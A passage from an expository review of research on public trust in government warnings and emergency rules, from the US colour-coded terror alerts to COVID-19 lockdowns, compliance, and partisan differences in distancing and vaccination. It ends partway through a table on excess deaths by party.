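The August 2004 alert was more specific than any before it, because Ridge named the financial institutions that al Qaeda had studied. It was also the only alert that the public could connect with later arrests. Members of a cell in London were arrested, although there is no evidence that the alert led to this. But the alert came three months before a presidential election, and Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic nomination, questioned it on CNN the same day. He said nobody could tell whether such warnings were genuine or political, and that he suspected "some of both".

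Many people shared his doubt. In a Fox News poll that week, 40% of Americans thought that increases in the alert level were at least partly political. In another August poll, 38% of likely voters believed that alerts might be used for political reasons, a weaker claim because it concerns only whether misuse is possible. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to abolish the colours.

In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), the sociologist Robb Willer tested whether warnings helped the president by comparing the dates of government terrorism warnings with Bush's approval in successive Gallup polls. Shapiro and Cohen report that he found an average rise of 3 points after the government raised the colour level. When he counted all major warnings and allowed for the economy and other events that usually affect approval, he estimated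 a gain of 2.75 points. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, although the warnings gave people no reason to think better of his economic policy.

The simple average of 3 points is unreliable because alerts tended to coincide with other news. The third orange alert began on 17 March 2003, two days before the invasion of Iraq, and Bush's approval then rose by 13 points. The fifth began in the month American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, when Bush's approval rose by 7 points. If the average covered only the first five increases, the 13-point rise could account for 2.6 of the 3 points. Willer's second estimate is better because it tries to remove the effects of such events, but it depends on whether he identified all the important ones and measured their effects correctly.

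Even a perfect estimate would show only that approval tended to rise after warnings. It could not show that anyone had timed the warnings to raise it, because honest warnings would presumably have had the same effect. To test for political timing, a researcher would have to compare the alerts with the intelligence available each day, including days when officials saw similar evidence and issued no warning, but that intelligence is mostly secret.

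Ridge said in 2005 that some people had sometimes been "really aggressive" about raising the alert level, and that his department had answered, "For that?" Shapiro and Cohen read this as tacit confirmation of political pressure, but it is weaker evidence than that. Ridge was describing an argument over how much evidence was enough, which officials can have without thinking about an election. His remark is also evidence that his department sometimes resisted. The clearest known manipulation, in February 2003, was apparently meant to avoid the cost and panic of a red alert.

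Whether the suspicion was correct mattered less to the alerts' credibility than the fact that nobody could disprove it. The administration had not said in advance what would justify an orange alert, so it could not show that it had followed a rule.

### How two newspapers covered the same alerts

Most people knew of the alerts only through the news, so the way newspapers described them mattered. *Do we stand on common ground?* (Pang, Jin and Cameron, 2006) compared 52 Homeland Security Department press releases with 91 articles from the liberal Washington Post and the conservative Washington Times, all dating from March 2002 to November 2004. Two trained coders rated how each text portrayed the threat, mostly on five-point scales.

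The Washington Times did not differ significantly from the department on the measures of threat or of the department's ability to deal with it. The Post differed in several ways. It presented the threat as shorter-lived, with an average of 3.1 compared with 4.0 for both the department and the Times, but also as more severe, at 4.6 compared with 4.3 for the department. Its articles also made the department seem less familiar with the situation than the department's own releases did.

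This is modest evidence of a political divide. The two newspapers differed most clearly on how long the threat would last, and they did not differ significantly on its severity. Pang and colleagues treat the papers as reflecting the opinions of liberal and conservative audiences, but they did not survey any readers. Some readers may not have shared their newspaper's politics, and the coverage does not show whether readers believed the alerts or acted on them.

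They also found, more damagingly for the department, that its own press releases showed no significant relationship between the official colour and how serious a threat they described. Someone who read only the releases would have struggled to tell from the description of the threat which colour was in force. Articles in both newspapers, by contrast, described a more serious threat when the colour was higher.

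### Alerts built on fair procedure

Shapiro and Cohen thought the government could make people trust alerts without showing them the intelligence. They relied on research into procedural fairness, which found that people who cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy are more willing to go along with its decisions if it seems to have made them by a fair process. This could apply to alerts because people can judge a process even when the evidence is secret.

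Under their plan, the department would agree with states, cities and companies, before any emergency, on a list of specific measures, such as an escort for trucks carrying dangerous chemicals or twice the usual number of guards at certain factories. They would also agree what kind of intelligence would justify each measure, and the more a measure would disrupt business, the stronger the evidence would have to be. In an emergency, the government would announce a colour for one region together with the measures it wanted there.

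A factory owner asked to double the guards would know roughly how strong the evidence was, without having to see it or take a politician's word for it, because she had helped to set the standard of evidence for such requests. Talking in advance would also reveal incompatible plans. One city planned to evacuate people into a neighbouring state after a radioactive attack but had not told that state, which planned to close its highways during a red alert.

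France already tied fixed actions, such as extra police at railway stations, to each alert level. Its national government could order these actions, whereas federal officials in the United States would have to persuade local officials to take them. Shapiro and Cohen proposed starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas. They also proposed making federal security grants conditional on taking part, because the original request for plans had offered local officials nothing in return.

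They admit that the negotiations would be expensive and might reveal to terrorists what sort of intelligence triggers an alert. Only officials and companies would take part, so a commuter would know about the fair procedure only from news reports, and might trust it no more than she had trusted the colours. The government would also have to keep to the agreed standards, and it had failed to follow its own internal rule in 2005. The idea resembles the announced trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu vaccination, and nobody tried either one.

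### The successor system

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two levels of alert: "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert was to describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, tell people what they could do, and carry an expiry date. The new system had no permanent level like yellow, so officials had nothing to announce when there was no alert.

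These changes dealt with several of the complaints about the old system, but the department set such a strict threshold for alerts that it issued none in more than four years. It issued none around the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 or the shootings in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Two weeks after San Bernardino, the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, to describe general trends in terrorism when officials knew of no specific plot. He had concluded that the government needed a way to warn people about dangers it could not specify, which was also Ridge's purpose in introducing the colours.

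## Trust and adherence in the COVID-19 pandemic

The colour-coded alerts had required almost nothing of ordinary Americans. In March 2020, governments across Western Europe ordered people to stay at home unless they had a valid reason to go out, because of a virus that most people knew only from the news. The lockdowns shut workplaces and kept families apart, yet trust in those governments rose.

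### Lockdowns or fear

People may have decided that a lockdown was necessary and rewarded the government for ordering one. Or the rising number of cases may have frightened them into trusting whoever was in charge, almost regardless of what the government did. The difference matters to anyone planning an emergency measure, because support that rests on fear should decline as people become less afraid, even if the government makes no mistakes.

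Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, favour the first explanation. Their online survey ran in 15 countries from 2 March to 3 April 2020, with about 1,000 adults in each, and seven of those countries began a national lockdown during that time. The survey firm sent invitations in batches, so whether someone answered before or after the lockdown began was largely chance. The two groups were similar in age, education and left–right views, but those who answered afterwards had more trust in the government, by 2.4% to 3.2% of the scale's full range, and were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the leader's party.

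Comparing survey answers from before and after a date can mislead if opinion was already changing. Suppose that trust starts at 50 out of 100 and rises by half a point a day for 20 days, and that a lockdown on day 11 has no effect. Average trust is 52.25 over the first ten days and 57.25 over the last ten, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the five-point increase to the lockdown.

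Bol and colleagues controlled for the number of days since the survey began and for each country's COVID-19 deaths. If fear had raised trust, trust should have grown as deaths rose or as days passed, but neither had a statistically significant relationship with trust. Closing schools or workplaces had no effect either. When the researchers randomly assigned false lockdown dates to countries 1,000 times, the false lockdowns almost never appeared to affect trust.

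However, they assumed that any trend was a straight line, and infections were accelerating in March 2020. If fear accelerated too, people who answered late in the month would have been more trusting than a straight line predicts, and they would have attributed some of the difference to the lockdown. The death count may have accounted for part of this, although deaths lag behind infections.

Schraff (2020), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, raised this kind of objection using a Dutch household survey from the same month. Trust had been rising before the Dutch lockdown, and once Schraff allowed for a curved trend, the lockdown's apparent effect disappeared. Trust followed the number of infections instead. The usual predictors of political trust, such as economic worries and trust in other people, also became less important as cases rose. Schraff concluded that anxiety had pushed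 aside people's usual reasons for trusting or distrusting politicians.

*From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) cites two other Dutch studies with differing results. In one, the first lockdown announcement substantially raised trust. In the other, which followed the same people over time, fear of infection mattered more than the restrictions.

Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a lockdown on the evening of 11 March, before the country had recorded a single COVID-19 death. Researchers happened to be surveying unemployed members of a mostly blue-collar insurance fund that week. Average trust in Frederiksen's administration, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.16 among the 852 people who answered before the announcement and 5.57 among the 1,273 who answered between then and the end of March. Trust was higher after the announcement even though these people had more reason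 than most to resent a lockdown, and the share who expected to find a job within two months fell from 52% to 46%. Trust in the courts also rose, although they had no part in the decision.

The Danish survey did not question the same people twice, so it cannot show that any individual became more trusting. When the researchers looked only at the week before and the week after the announcement, the estimated gain was about 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. On 12 March the government also suspended many of the obligations attached to unemployment benefit, which must have pleased this group, but the effect remained after the researchers allowed for this.

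Even a perfect Danish study could not have shown why trust in the prime minister rose after she announced school closures on television. The announcement was evidence of the danger as well as a response to it. Viewers could have trusted her more because she acted or because she alarmed them, and the survey would have recorded the same increase in either case.

### Austria and France

To separate the two explanations, researchers had to ask people how frightened they were and what they thought of the restrictions, then question them again later. Kritzinger and colleagues (2021) did this in *'Rally round the flag'*, surveying about 1,500 people in Austria and up to 2,000 in France from March 2020 until the summer.

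On a scale from 0 to 1, Austrians' average trust in their government rose from just below 0.5 in January to 0.7 in late March. It then fell steadily for three months. In France, average trust in the government began at about 0.3 and changed little.

Evidence from Austria supports both explanations. People who saw a greater danger to public health trusted the government more, and among those who considered the danger very large, trust was high whichever party they had voted for. As individuals became less worried, their trust fell, especially if they had voted for the opposition. Trust also fell among people who went from considering the measures appropriate to considering them too extreme, whichever party they supported. Fear of economic damage had little to do with trust.

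In France, people who feared more for public health trusted the government no more than others did. One reason may be political opposition. Every party in the Austrian parliament backed the lockdown at once, whereas left-wing members of the French parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained. This fits Richard Brody's theory that the public rallies behind the government when opposition leaders keep quiet. But the French government was also less trusted to begin with, and France had a much worse epidemic, in which hospitals had to send patients to Germany and Austria. In late March and early April, about 60% of French respondents said that the government was doing too little, so it was unlikely to gain trust from their fear. A comparison of only two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

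(Bol and colleagues included France among their seven lockdown countries and found much the same average effect when they left out any one of them. A small average rise across seven countries is compatible with a large one in Austria and almost none in France.)

New Zealanders who voted for the opposition likewise stopped rallying behind the government sooner than those who voted for it, according to *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*. In *Who rallies around the flag?*, Hegewald and Schraff (2024) found that how strongly Dutch people rallied depended on their age and on how much they had trusted politicians beforehand. Zoch and Wamsler note that the rally in Italy was strong but short, and that populist voters largely did not join it.

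### Two years of restrictions

In Germany the extra trust lasted much longer. Zoch and Wamsler used a long-running national panel in which the same adults were asked, twice before the pandemic and twice during it, how much they trusted nine institutions, including the federal government, the police, banks and the press. This let the researchers compare people's answers during the pandemic with what the same people had said before it. Their results cover 6,501 people, who gave 21,001 sets of answers between 2017 and 2022.

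Average trust rose from 2.37 before the pandemic to 2.55 in the winter of 2020–21, on a scale from 1 to 4. It stayed up until January 2021, ten months after the first lockdown, and had begun to slip by February. By the following winter, the average was slightly below its pre-pandemic level. Trust in the federal government and parliament had fallen much of the way back but was still higher than before the pandemic, while trust in the police and social media was lower. The interviews took place only in autumn and winter, so these figures do not include the peak of spring 2020.

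LIfBi's *Political trust in times of crisis* (2025), a later summary from the institute that runs the panel, extends the results to 2023 and covers 7,008 people interviewed up to five times. Because it draws on the same panel, it is not independent confirmation of the rise. It adds that trust in the police and in newspapers had still not recovered by 2023. The institute suggests that people had grown critical of how officers enforced curfews and limits on meeting, which is plausible, though the survey did not test it.

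Zoch and Wamsler attribute some of the decline in trust in the second year to strict measures such as curfews and long school closures. Their evidence is weaker than their summary implies. Before they took the restrictions into account, trust in the second year was 0.09 points below its pre-pandemic level, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.01. Afterwards it was 0.05 points below, with a standard error of 0.05. The second estimate is so uncertain that the restrictions could explain all of the decline or none of it. No single restriction had a statistically significant relationship with trust that year.

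Schulz (2025) interviewed a different group of Germans three times over about a year and also found a sharp fall in political trust after the second round. Schulz drew attention to people's fears about the restrictions' effects on German society, as distinct from their effects on individuals.

Boehm and colleagues (2023), in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, report surveys in England that began after the first wave. Trust was lowest around New Year 2021, when infections were highest and the third national lockdown was about to begin. Only 27.7% of respondents then had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the government to control the virus. Trust was highest in late March 2021, when there were few cases and the rules were being relaxed, but even then fewer than half of respondents (44.0%) had that much trust. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the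 idea that fear creates trust.

In the first weeks of the pandemic, a surge in cases looked like an external threat. By the following winter, many people in England presumably saw another surge as evidence that the government had failed. Something similar may have happened in Germany, where trust in the winter of 2020–21 was somewhat higher in areas with high infections but lower in districts doing worse than the national average. An anxious public may therefore rally to its government at the start of an emergency but blame it when the danger returns.

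### Whether trust made people comply

Many studies found that people who trusted the authorities were more likely to follow the rules. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* describes consistent correlations between political trust and both support for the measures and changes in behaviour. In *Pandemic politics* (2021), which used surveys from eleven democracies in spring 2020, approval of the measures depended strongly on trust in national leaders. The relationship was strongest among opposition voters, who had to overcome their dislike of the governing party before they could approve of what it did. In polarised countries hardly any of them trusted the government, so trust could do little to win them over. (The United States, where party differences were especially large, comes later.)

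A correlation between trust and compliance could arise in several ways. Trust may lead people to comply. But people who have stayed at home for a month may also come to think well of the government that asked them to, because otherwise they would feel foolish. And if good compliance makes the restrictions work, the government will gain trust from their success.

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, ruled out some of these possibilities by using trust measured before the pandemic. They compared earlier surveys of trust in politicians across European regions with phone-location data showing how much movement fell around the time of the lockdown announcements. People went out less everywhere, but non-essential trips fell more in high-trust regions than in low-trust ones, and the difference grew as national rules became stricter.

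The success of a lockdown cannot have affected trust measured in earlier years, but the design cannot rule out other differences between the regions as an explanation. If people in high-trust regions are more likely to have office jobs and a spare bedroom, staying at home will be easier for them whether or not they believe the prime minister. Researchers can adjust for income and occupation, but only as far as the regional statistics available allow.

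*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet* in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, is the largest comparison of countries. It covered infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries that experts had rated as well prepared for a pandemic did no better than others. Those where people trusted the government, and especially those where people trusted one another, had fewer infections. This study also doesn't establish that trust caused the difference. If it did, the researchers calculated, infections worldwide would have been about 13% lower had every country matched Denmark's trust in government, and about 40% lower had every country matched its trust in other people.

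These percentages are easy to misuse because they assume that a country's trust could rise to the Danish level while everything else stayed the same, which is impossible. The researchers adjusted the infection rates for national income, population density and a few other factors. But Denmark also has little corruption and generous sick pay, and workers who lose no wages by staying at home with a cough will infect fewer colleagues.

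Trust in government helps people believe that the danger is real and the rule sensible, while trust in other people gives them reason to expect that their neighbours will follow the rule too, so that their own sacrifice is not wasted. That expectation counters the fear of being a sucker that Chester Bowles saw in American rationing. The two kinds of trust can also change separately. Aassve and colleagues (2024), in *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis*, studied how they diverged during the pandemic as people judged their government's performance.

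Trust can even reduce caution. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, describes an international study in which people who trusted their government saw less risk from the virus, perhaps because they assumed somebody was dealing with it. People also tend to follow the example of neighbours they trust, and the review cites American evidence that trust in other people went with lower compliance in close-knit counties where most people rejected the rules.

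Trust probably made people somewhat more willing to comply. Bargain and Aminjonov's regional comparison is the best evidence, because it uses trust measured before the pandemic and behaviour recorded by phones. The size of the effect is much less certain, and a government facing an emergency can do little about how much people trusted it five years earlier.

### The argument over fatigue

On 9 March 2020, two weeks before Britain's first lockdown, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned at a press conference that if restrictions began too early, people would tire of them and struggle to keep going. More than 600 behavioural scientists soon signed an open letter asking what evidence there was for this. Their question was reasonable, because no modern democracy had tried to keep its whole population at home for months.

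In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Petherick and colleagues (2021) used surveys of almost 240,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020. Mask wearing rose steadily, while physical distancing declined slightly. The decline slowed over time, partly reversed late in the year, and was smaller in countries where people trusted one another more.

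The researchers attributed the contrast to how demanding each behaviour was. Wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit, whereas every week of distancing adds another missed birthday or another week without customers. If this is right, people were not growing tired of rules in general, and a government could expect them to follow some rules for much longer than others. However, many countries also made masks compulsory during 2020 and relaxed their lockdowns in the summer, so some of the change in both behaviours was people doing what their governments now asked.

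These figures were averages, so they don't show whether everybody slipped a little or a few people gave up. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022) could distinguish the two because it surveyed about 50,000 British adults repeatedly over the first year. Most people reported similar, high compliance in the first and second waves. A minority became less compliant, and they tended to be younger, healthier and more willing to take risks. The decline therefore seems to reflect general fatigue less than the behaviour of one group who faced little danger themselves and increasingly acted accordingly. The participants were volunteers, though, and people who tired of the rules may well have stopped answering the surveys too.

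In *Pandemic fatigue?*, an article in the *BMJ*, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury (2021) argued that the idea of pandemic fatigue misrepresented how people had behaved. Surveys showed very high adherence to most rules, even when people found them a hardship. Adherence was far lower for self-isolation, which required people who had symptoms, or had been close to an infected person, to stay at home completely. Reicher and Drury attributed this to a lack of money and practical help, because people on low wages could not afford to miss work and people living alone still needed groceries. On this account, paying such people might help them, but lecturing them about their motivation would not.

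Reicher and Drury also thought talk of fatigue could do harm. Newspapers covered crowded beaches and illegal parties much more than the millions of people who stayed home, so readers could easily conclude that everyone else had stopped following the rules.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. If adherence to distancing fell from 95% of people to 90%, Reicher and Drury could fairly call it high, and a worried official could fairly reply that the number of people breaking the rule had doubled. The second description may matter more for the spread of a virus.

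They disagree about the cause. In 2020 the danger, the rules and people's ability to follow them were all changing, so a fall in compliance was not by itself evidence of weariness. Distancing also partially recovered late in the year, when infections were rising again. This counts against weariness as the main cause, since people do not usually recover from weariness while its cause continues. But the decline appeared in many countries at once and across most social groups, which low pay or one government's mistakes cannot easily explain. The evidence fits reasonably well with a modest amount of real weariness, mainly with the most demanding rules, but not with Whitty's fear that people would soon give up.

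### Officials who broke the rules

In late March 2020, when the British government was telling people to stay at home, Dominic Cummings drove about 260 miles from London to his parents' farm near Durham with his wife, who had been ill, and their young son. Cummings was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. While he was there he also drove to the town of Barnard Castle, and he later said he did this to check that his eyesight was good enough for the journey home. Two newspapers reported the trip to Durham on 22 May. Johnson defended him, and Cummings kept his job.

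*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), published in the *Lancet*, used some 220,000 responses from about 40,000 people in a British panel between late April and early June. The panel collected answers every day, so the researchers could track the public's reaction. In England, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic began to fall on 22 May and dropped quickly over the following days. Confidence did not fall comparably in Scotland or Wales, where respondents were judging their own governments.

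That comparison makes the affair by far the most likely cause, because a change in the epidemic or the general mood would probably have shown up in Scotland and Wales too. It is not conclusive, since confidence may already have been fragile in England, where the government had begun to relax the lockdown earlier in May with a new slogan that many people found confusing.

The affair's effect on people's behaviour is harder to determine. The government was lifting restrictions in the same weeks, so people would have gone out more in June even if Cummings had stayed in London. Most people continued to report following the main rules, so compliance could continue for some time after consent had weakened. Many anecdotes describe people telling the police that they were only doing what Cummings had done, but nobody knows whether those people would otherwise have obeyed.

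A similar scandal followed the Cummings affair in late 2021, when newspapers began reporting on gatherings held in Downing Street and other government buildings while the law forbade most people to meet. People learned that some of the officials who wrote the rules had been drinking together while families were attending funerals in very small numbers. The police later issued 126 fines, including one to Johnson.

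The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It rejected the early warnings about fatigue, concluding that the idea had no grounding in behavioural science. It also found that the first lockdown had come too late. According to the modelling it relied on, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The untested assumption that the public would tire of restrictions contributed to the delay, but there were other reasons for it, so not all of those deaths can be blamed on that assumption.

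On rule-breaking, the Inquiry concluded that the conduct of politicians and their advisers had undermined public confidence and increased the risk that people would stop following the rules. The daily surveys directly support the first claim, at least for Cummings. The second is a judgement about risk, and no study has shown how many people broke a rule because an official had. The judgement is still reasonable, because people who cannot see the danger for themselves will look at how the best-informed people behave, and Cummings, who knew as much about the virus as almost anyone in the country, had travelled by car during lockdown.

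## The partisan split over COVID-19 measures in the United States

British ministers and their scientific advisers gave the public largely the same message about the virus, even if some of them broke their own rules. In the United States, President Trump compared COVID-19 to seasonal flu, said it was under control and openly disagreed with public health experts. His approval rating rose only slightly, from 44% in early March 2020 to 49% later that month in Gallup polls, and he soon lost the gain.

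### How early the parties split

In February 2020 a Marist poll asked Americans whether the coronavirus was a real threat or whether people had blown it out of proportion. About the same share of Republicans (72%) and Democrats called it a real threat. By 13–14 March, 40% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats did. The question exaggerates the disagreement a little, because a person could think both that the virus was dangerous and that the news coverage was overdone. But a gap of more than 30 points had opened within about a month, before any state had ordered residents to stay at home.

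Behaviour differed by party almost as early. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 adults from 20 to 23 March, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. They asked what people had done because of the virus and adjusted the answers for age, race, education, income, state and whether they lived in a city. The table compares the remaining party difference with the difference between people earning $150,000 a year and those earning $50,000.

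| What people said they had done | All respondents | Democrats minus Republicans | Higher minus lower income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 points | 8 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 points | 1 point |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 12 points | 2 points |
| Washed their hands more | 85% | 9 points | 5 points |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 points | 15 points |

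Only travel plans depended more on income than on party. Most Republicans were already taking the main precautions. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support limits on international travel, and the parties did not differ over limits on domestic travel, so Republicans did not object to restrictions in general.

The three researchers surveyed the same people five more times, the last in March 2021. Pepinsky (2020), in *The Partisan Divide on COVID-19 is Growing*, reported that by the end of June fewer Republicans were avoiding contact and gatherings than in March, while Democrats had not changed. Democrats apparently kept up their precautions even though worry was falling in both parties. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, found that the gap between the parties had not narrowed by February 2021 in either phone-location data or 13,334 survey responses.

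*Impact of political partisanship on public interest in infection prevention measures* reports that people in more Democratic states searched the internet more for terms such as "masks" and "quarantine", but that this link weakened over three waves of infection. The weakening is poor evidence that behaviour converged, since people who have worn masks for six months have little reason to search for them.

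### What phone locations add

A Republican who went out more than a Democrat in April 2020 may have done so because they lived somewhere with less virus. Democrats were more likely to live in the dense cities where the epidemic struck first. *Conservative Media Use and COVID-19 Related Behavior* also cites research showing that states with Republican governors were slower to announce distancing rules. The share of people who could work from home matters too, as in the comparison of European regions.

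In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) tried to remove these differences one at a time. They used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places in each county from late January to mid-July 2020. They measured how Republican a county was by Trump's share of its 2016 vote. They compared each county with itself in January, which removed lasting differences between, say, a ranching county and a suburb. They then compared counties in the same state in the same week, so that a governor's order applied to both. Finally, they adjusted for local stay-at-home orders, cases, deaths, density, age, income, race, occupation, public transport and weather, and let the influence of each factor change from week to week.

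In February 2020, how often people went out did not differ significantly between more and less Republican counties. A difference appeared in March and grew. In the week of 6 April, when Americans went out least, people made 11.5% more visits in counties where Trump had won about 81% of the vote than in counties where he had won about 41%. In the week of 11 May, the difference was 15.2%. The same method showed no such pattern in 2019, so people in Republican counties do not simply go out more every spring.

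Those percentages represent fairly few visits. Visits nationwide had fallen by 64% by early April, so a county with 100 visits in January would typically have had 36, and 11.5% more is about four extra visits. In May, it would have been seven or eight on top of about 50. Republican counties had cut back nearly as much as Democratic ones at first but returned to normal sooner.

Gollwitzer and colleagues reported a larger gap. According to *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a Johns Hopkins review of their work, they tracked about 15 million phones in 3,025 counties from 9 March to 29 May. By their measures, movement and non-essential visits fell by an average of 24% in counties that had voted for Trump and 38% in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. These are raw averages, so they also reflect differences between places such as New York and Nebraska.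 The link with party remained after the researchers adjusted for race, age, income, infections, commuting time, type of employment and state rules.

No study can adjust for every difference between counties. The Johns Hopkins reviewers point out that city and county rules could still have mattered, and that people in some places must drive a long way for groceries. Two counties with the same share of office workers may also differ in how many employers let them stay at home. A general distrust of authority could have led people both to vote for Trump and to ignore health advice, in which case party would only be a marker of the cause. County averages also cannot show which residents were going out, so in a county that voted 60% for Trump, it could in principle have been the Democrats.

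Allcott and colleagues surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. After adjustment, strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with other people by 72.1%, and strong Republicans by 67.8%. They differed more in their beliefs about the risk of infection. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month without any distancing at 60.5%, and strong Republicans put it at 49.6%. The gaps also appeared between people in the same county.

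Some of this could have been what researchers call partisan cheerleading, where people give the answer that flatters their side without believing it. To find out, the team asked everybody to predict how many new cases the country would confirm in April and offered a random half of them a chance to win up to $100 for accuracy. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 and strong Republicans about 174,000, and the prospect of money did not shrink the difference. It did shrink the party gap on an openly political question, so the method can detect cheerleading when there is some. People apparently meant what they said about the virus. (Both sides were far too optimistic, since the country confirmed more than 800,000 new cases that month.)

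Disagreement makes distancing more burdensome overall, even if the total amount stays the same. Suppose two neighbours each lose 1 from the first dinner they cancel, 2 from the second and 3 from the third. If each cancels two, they lose 6 in total. If the worried one cancels three and the unworried one cancels one, they still cancel four dinners but lose 7. Using this logic, Allcott and colleagues estimate the extra loss from differing beliefs at about $2.7 billion a year for the whole country, or roughly $8 a person. The estimate is very rough because it relies on what survey respondents said they would want to be paid for a month of isolation.

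### Leaders or older differences

Republicans may have been wary of health advice long before Trump discussed the virus. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites a study in which conservatives' trust in science fell steadily from 1974 to 2010, while that of liberals and moderates remained stable. If the parties already differed in how much they trusted science, any epidemic might have divided them.

Earlier epidemics hardly divided the parties. According to an analysis of many polls from different outbreaks, reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Democrats before COVID-19 were only about 5% more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about infection, and the parties differed by less than 2% on vaccine hesitancy. During COVID-19 both gaps grew to nearly 25%. Under President Obama, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get the vaccine his government offered against the 2009 swine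 flu, and more worried about Ebola in 2014. Distrust of a Democratic president could explain both differences. It cannot explain why Republicans were less worried than Democrats in March 2020, under a Republican president, but that president's reassurances can.

Gadarian and colleagues could not identify the mechanism behind the party gap in health behaviour in their first survey. In later rounds, support for or opposition to Trump accounted for nearly all of the gap, and ideology added little. Conservatives who disliked Trump thus behaved more like Democrats than like Trump's supporters. This fits the idea that people took their cue from him, although people who already doubted doctors may also have found him more appealing.

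Natural experiments give stronger evidence about the effect of news coverage. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity had politically similar audiences on Fox News, but Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February, while Hannity dismissed the danger until mid-March. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared places where one host drew more viewers for reasons such as broadcast times, and found more cases and deaths at first where Hannity was more popular. Allcott and colleagues list this among three studies in which people exposed roughly at random to reassuring news did less social distancing. Yet Gadarian and colleagues found that the party gap remained after adjusting for right-wing news. Both results can be true if broadcasters influenced their viewers but most Republicans got the same message elsewhere, including from the president.

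In *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, Grossman, Kim and Rexer (2020) used phone locations to track movement in about 3,100 counties in March 2020, and used Twitter to date each governor's advice to stay at home. The advice usually came before any legal order and reduced movement about as much as the order did. They found that it worked better in Democratic counties, and that among those counties it worked best where the governor was a Republican. Democrats presumably found the warning more credible from a Republican governor because it departed from the president's line. In an experiment described in *Correlates of COVID-19 Preventative Behaviors before and after Vaccination Availability*, conservatives trusted a distancing message more when a Republican delivered it.

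In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus more persistently than Trump did. *The Social Lives of Infectious Diseases* blames him for encouraging supporters, including some doctors, to ignore health advice, but does not test the claim. The economists Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata tested it by comparing phone-location data from Brazilian towns before and after his most prominent statements in March 2020. They found that distancing fell in towns that had voted for him relative to towns that had not. The change began within days of a speech, so existing differences in values or population density cannot easily explain it.

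Canada is a useful comparison because it shares much of its television with the United States and also has a large conservative party. Eric Merkley and colleagues examined Canadian members of Parliament's Twitter posts from the spring of 2020 and found no member of any party playing down the pandemic. Party made little difference to how much Canadians practised social distancing. In the United States, *The health costs of losing political representation* cites a study in which party was the most important predictor of whether people wore a mask. Canadian parties were already less hostile to one another, so agreement among politicians may not fully explain the smaller divide among the public. That agreement had broken down by early 2022, when several Conservative politicians backed lorry drivers who blocked central Ottawa in protest against vaccine mandates.

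Overall, the evidence suggests that leaders and broadcasters were the main reason the American gap opened so fast. But a politician who has helped to create doubt may not be able to remove it. Trump's administration had paid for the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed.

### Whether nearby deaths narrowed the gap

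If people judged the virus by what they saw, party should have mattered less as people nearby began to die. In late March 2020, the number of cases and deaths in a respondent's county was unrelated to any of the 38 behaviours and opinions that Gadarian and colleagues measured. However, most counties had seen few deaths by then, so people had little to react to.

*Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) covered a longer period. It found that Republican partisanship was associated with less movement when deaths rose, but with more movement when rules became stricter and as time passed. Republicans may therefore have responded to the disease while resisting the government's instructions. If so, a threat that becomes visible can persuade sceptics even where official orders antagonise them.

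Fan and colleagues found that the partisan gap persisted even among people at heightened risk of dying if infected. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) describes a survey of 6,383 adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than job or wage loss did.

### Vaccination and deaths

The partisan gap was much wider over vaccination than it had been over distancing. Polling by the health-policy organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose by September 2021.

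Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked for the consequences in Florida and Ohio. They matched 538,159 deaths from 2018 to 2021 to 2017 voter files, so they knew each person's party without inferring it from the county. They used the deaths from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each age group and party would have died in each county without a pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that estimate.

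| Period | Republican excess | Democratic excess | Difference after adjusting for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
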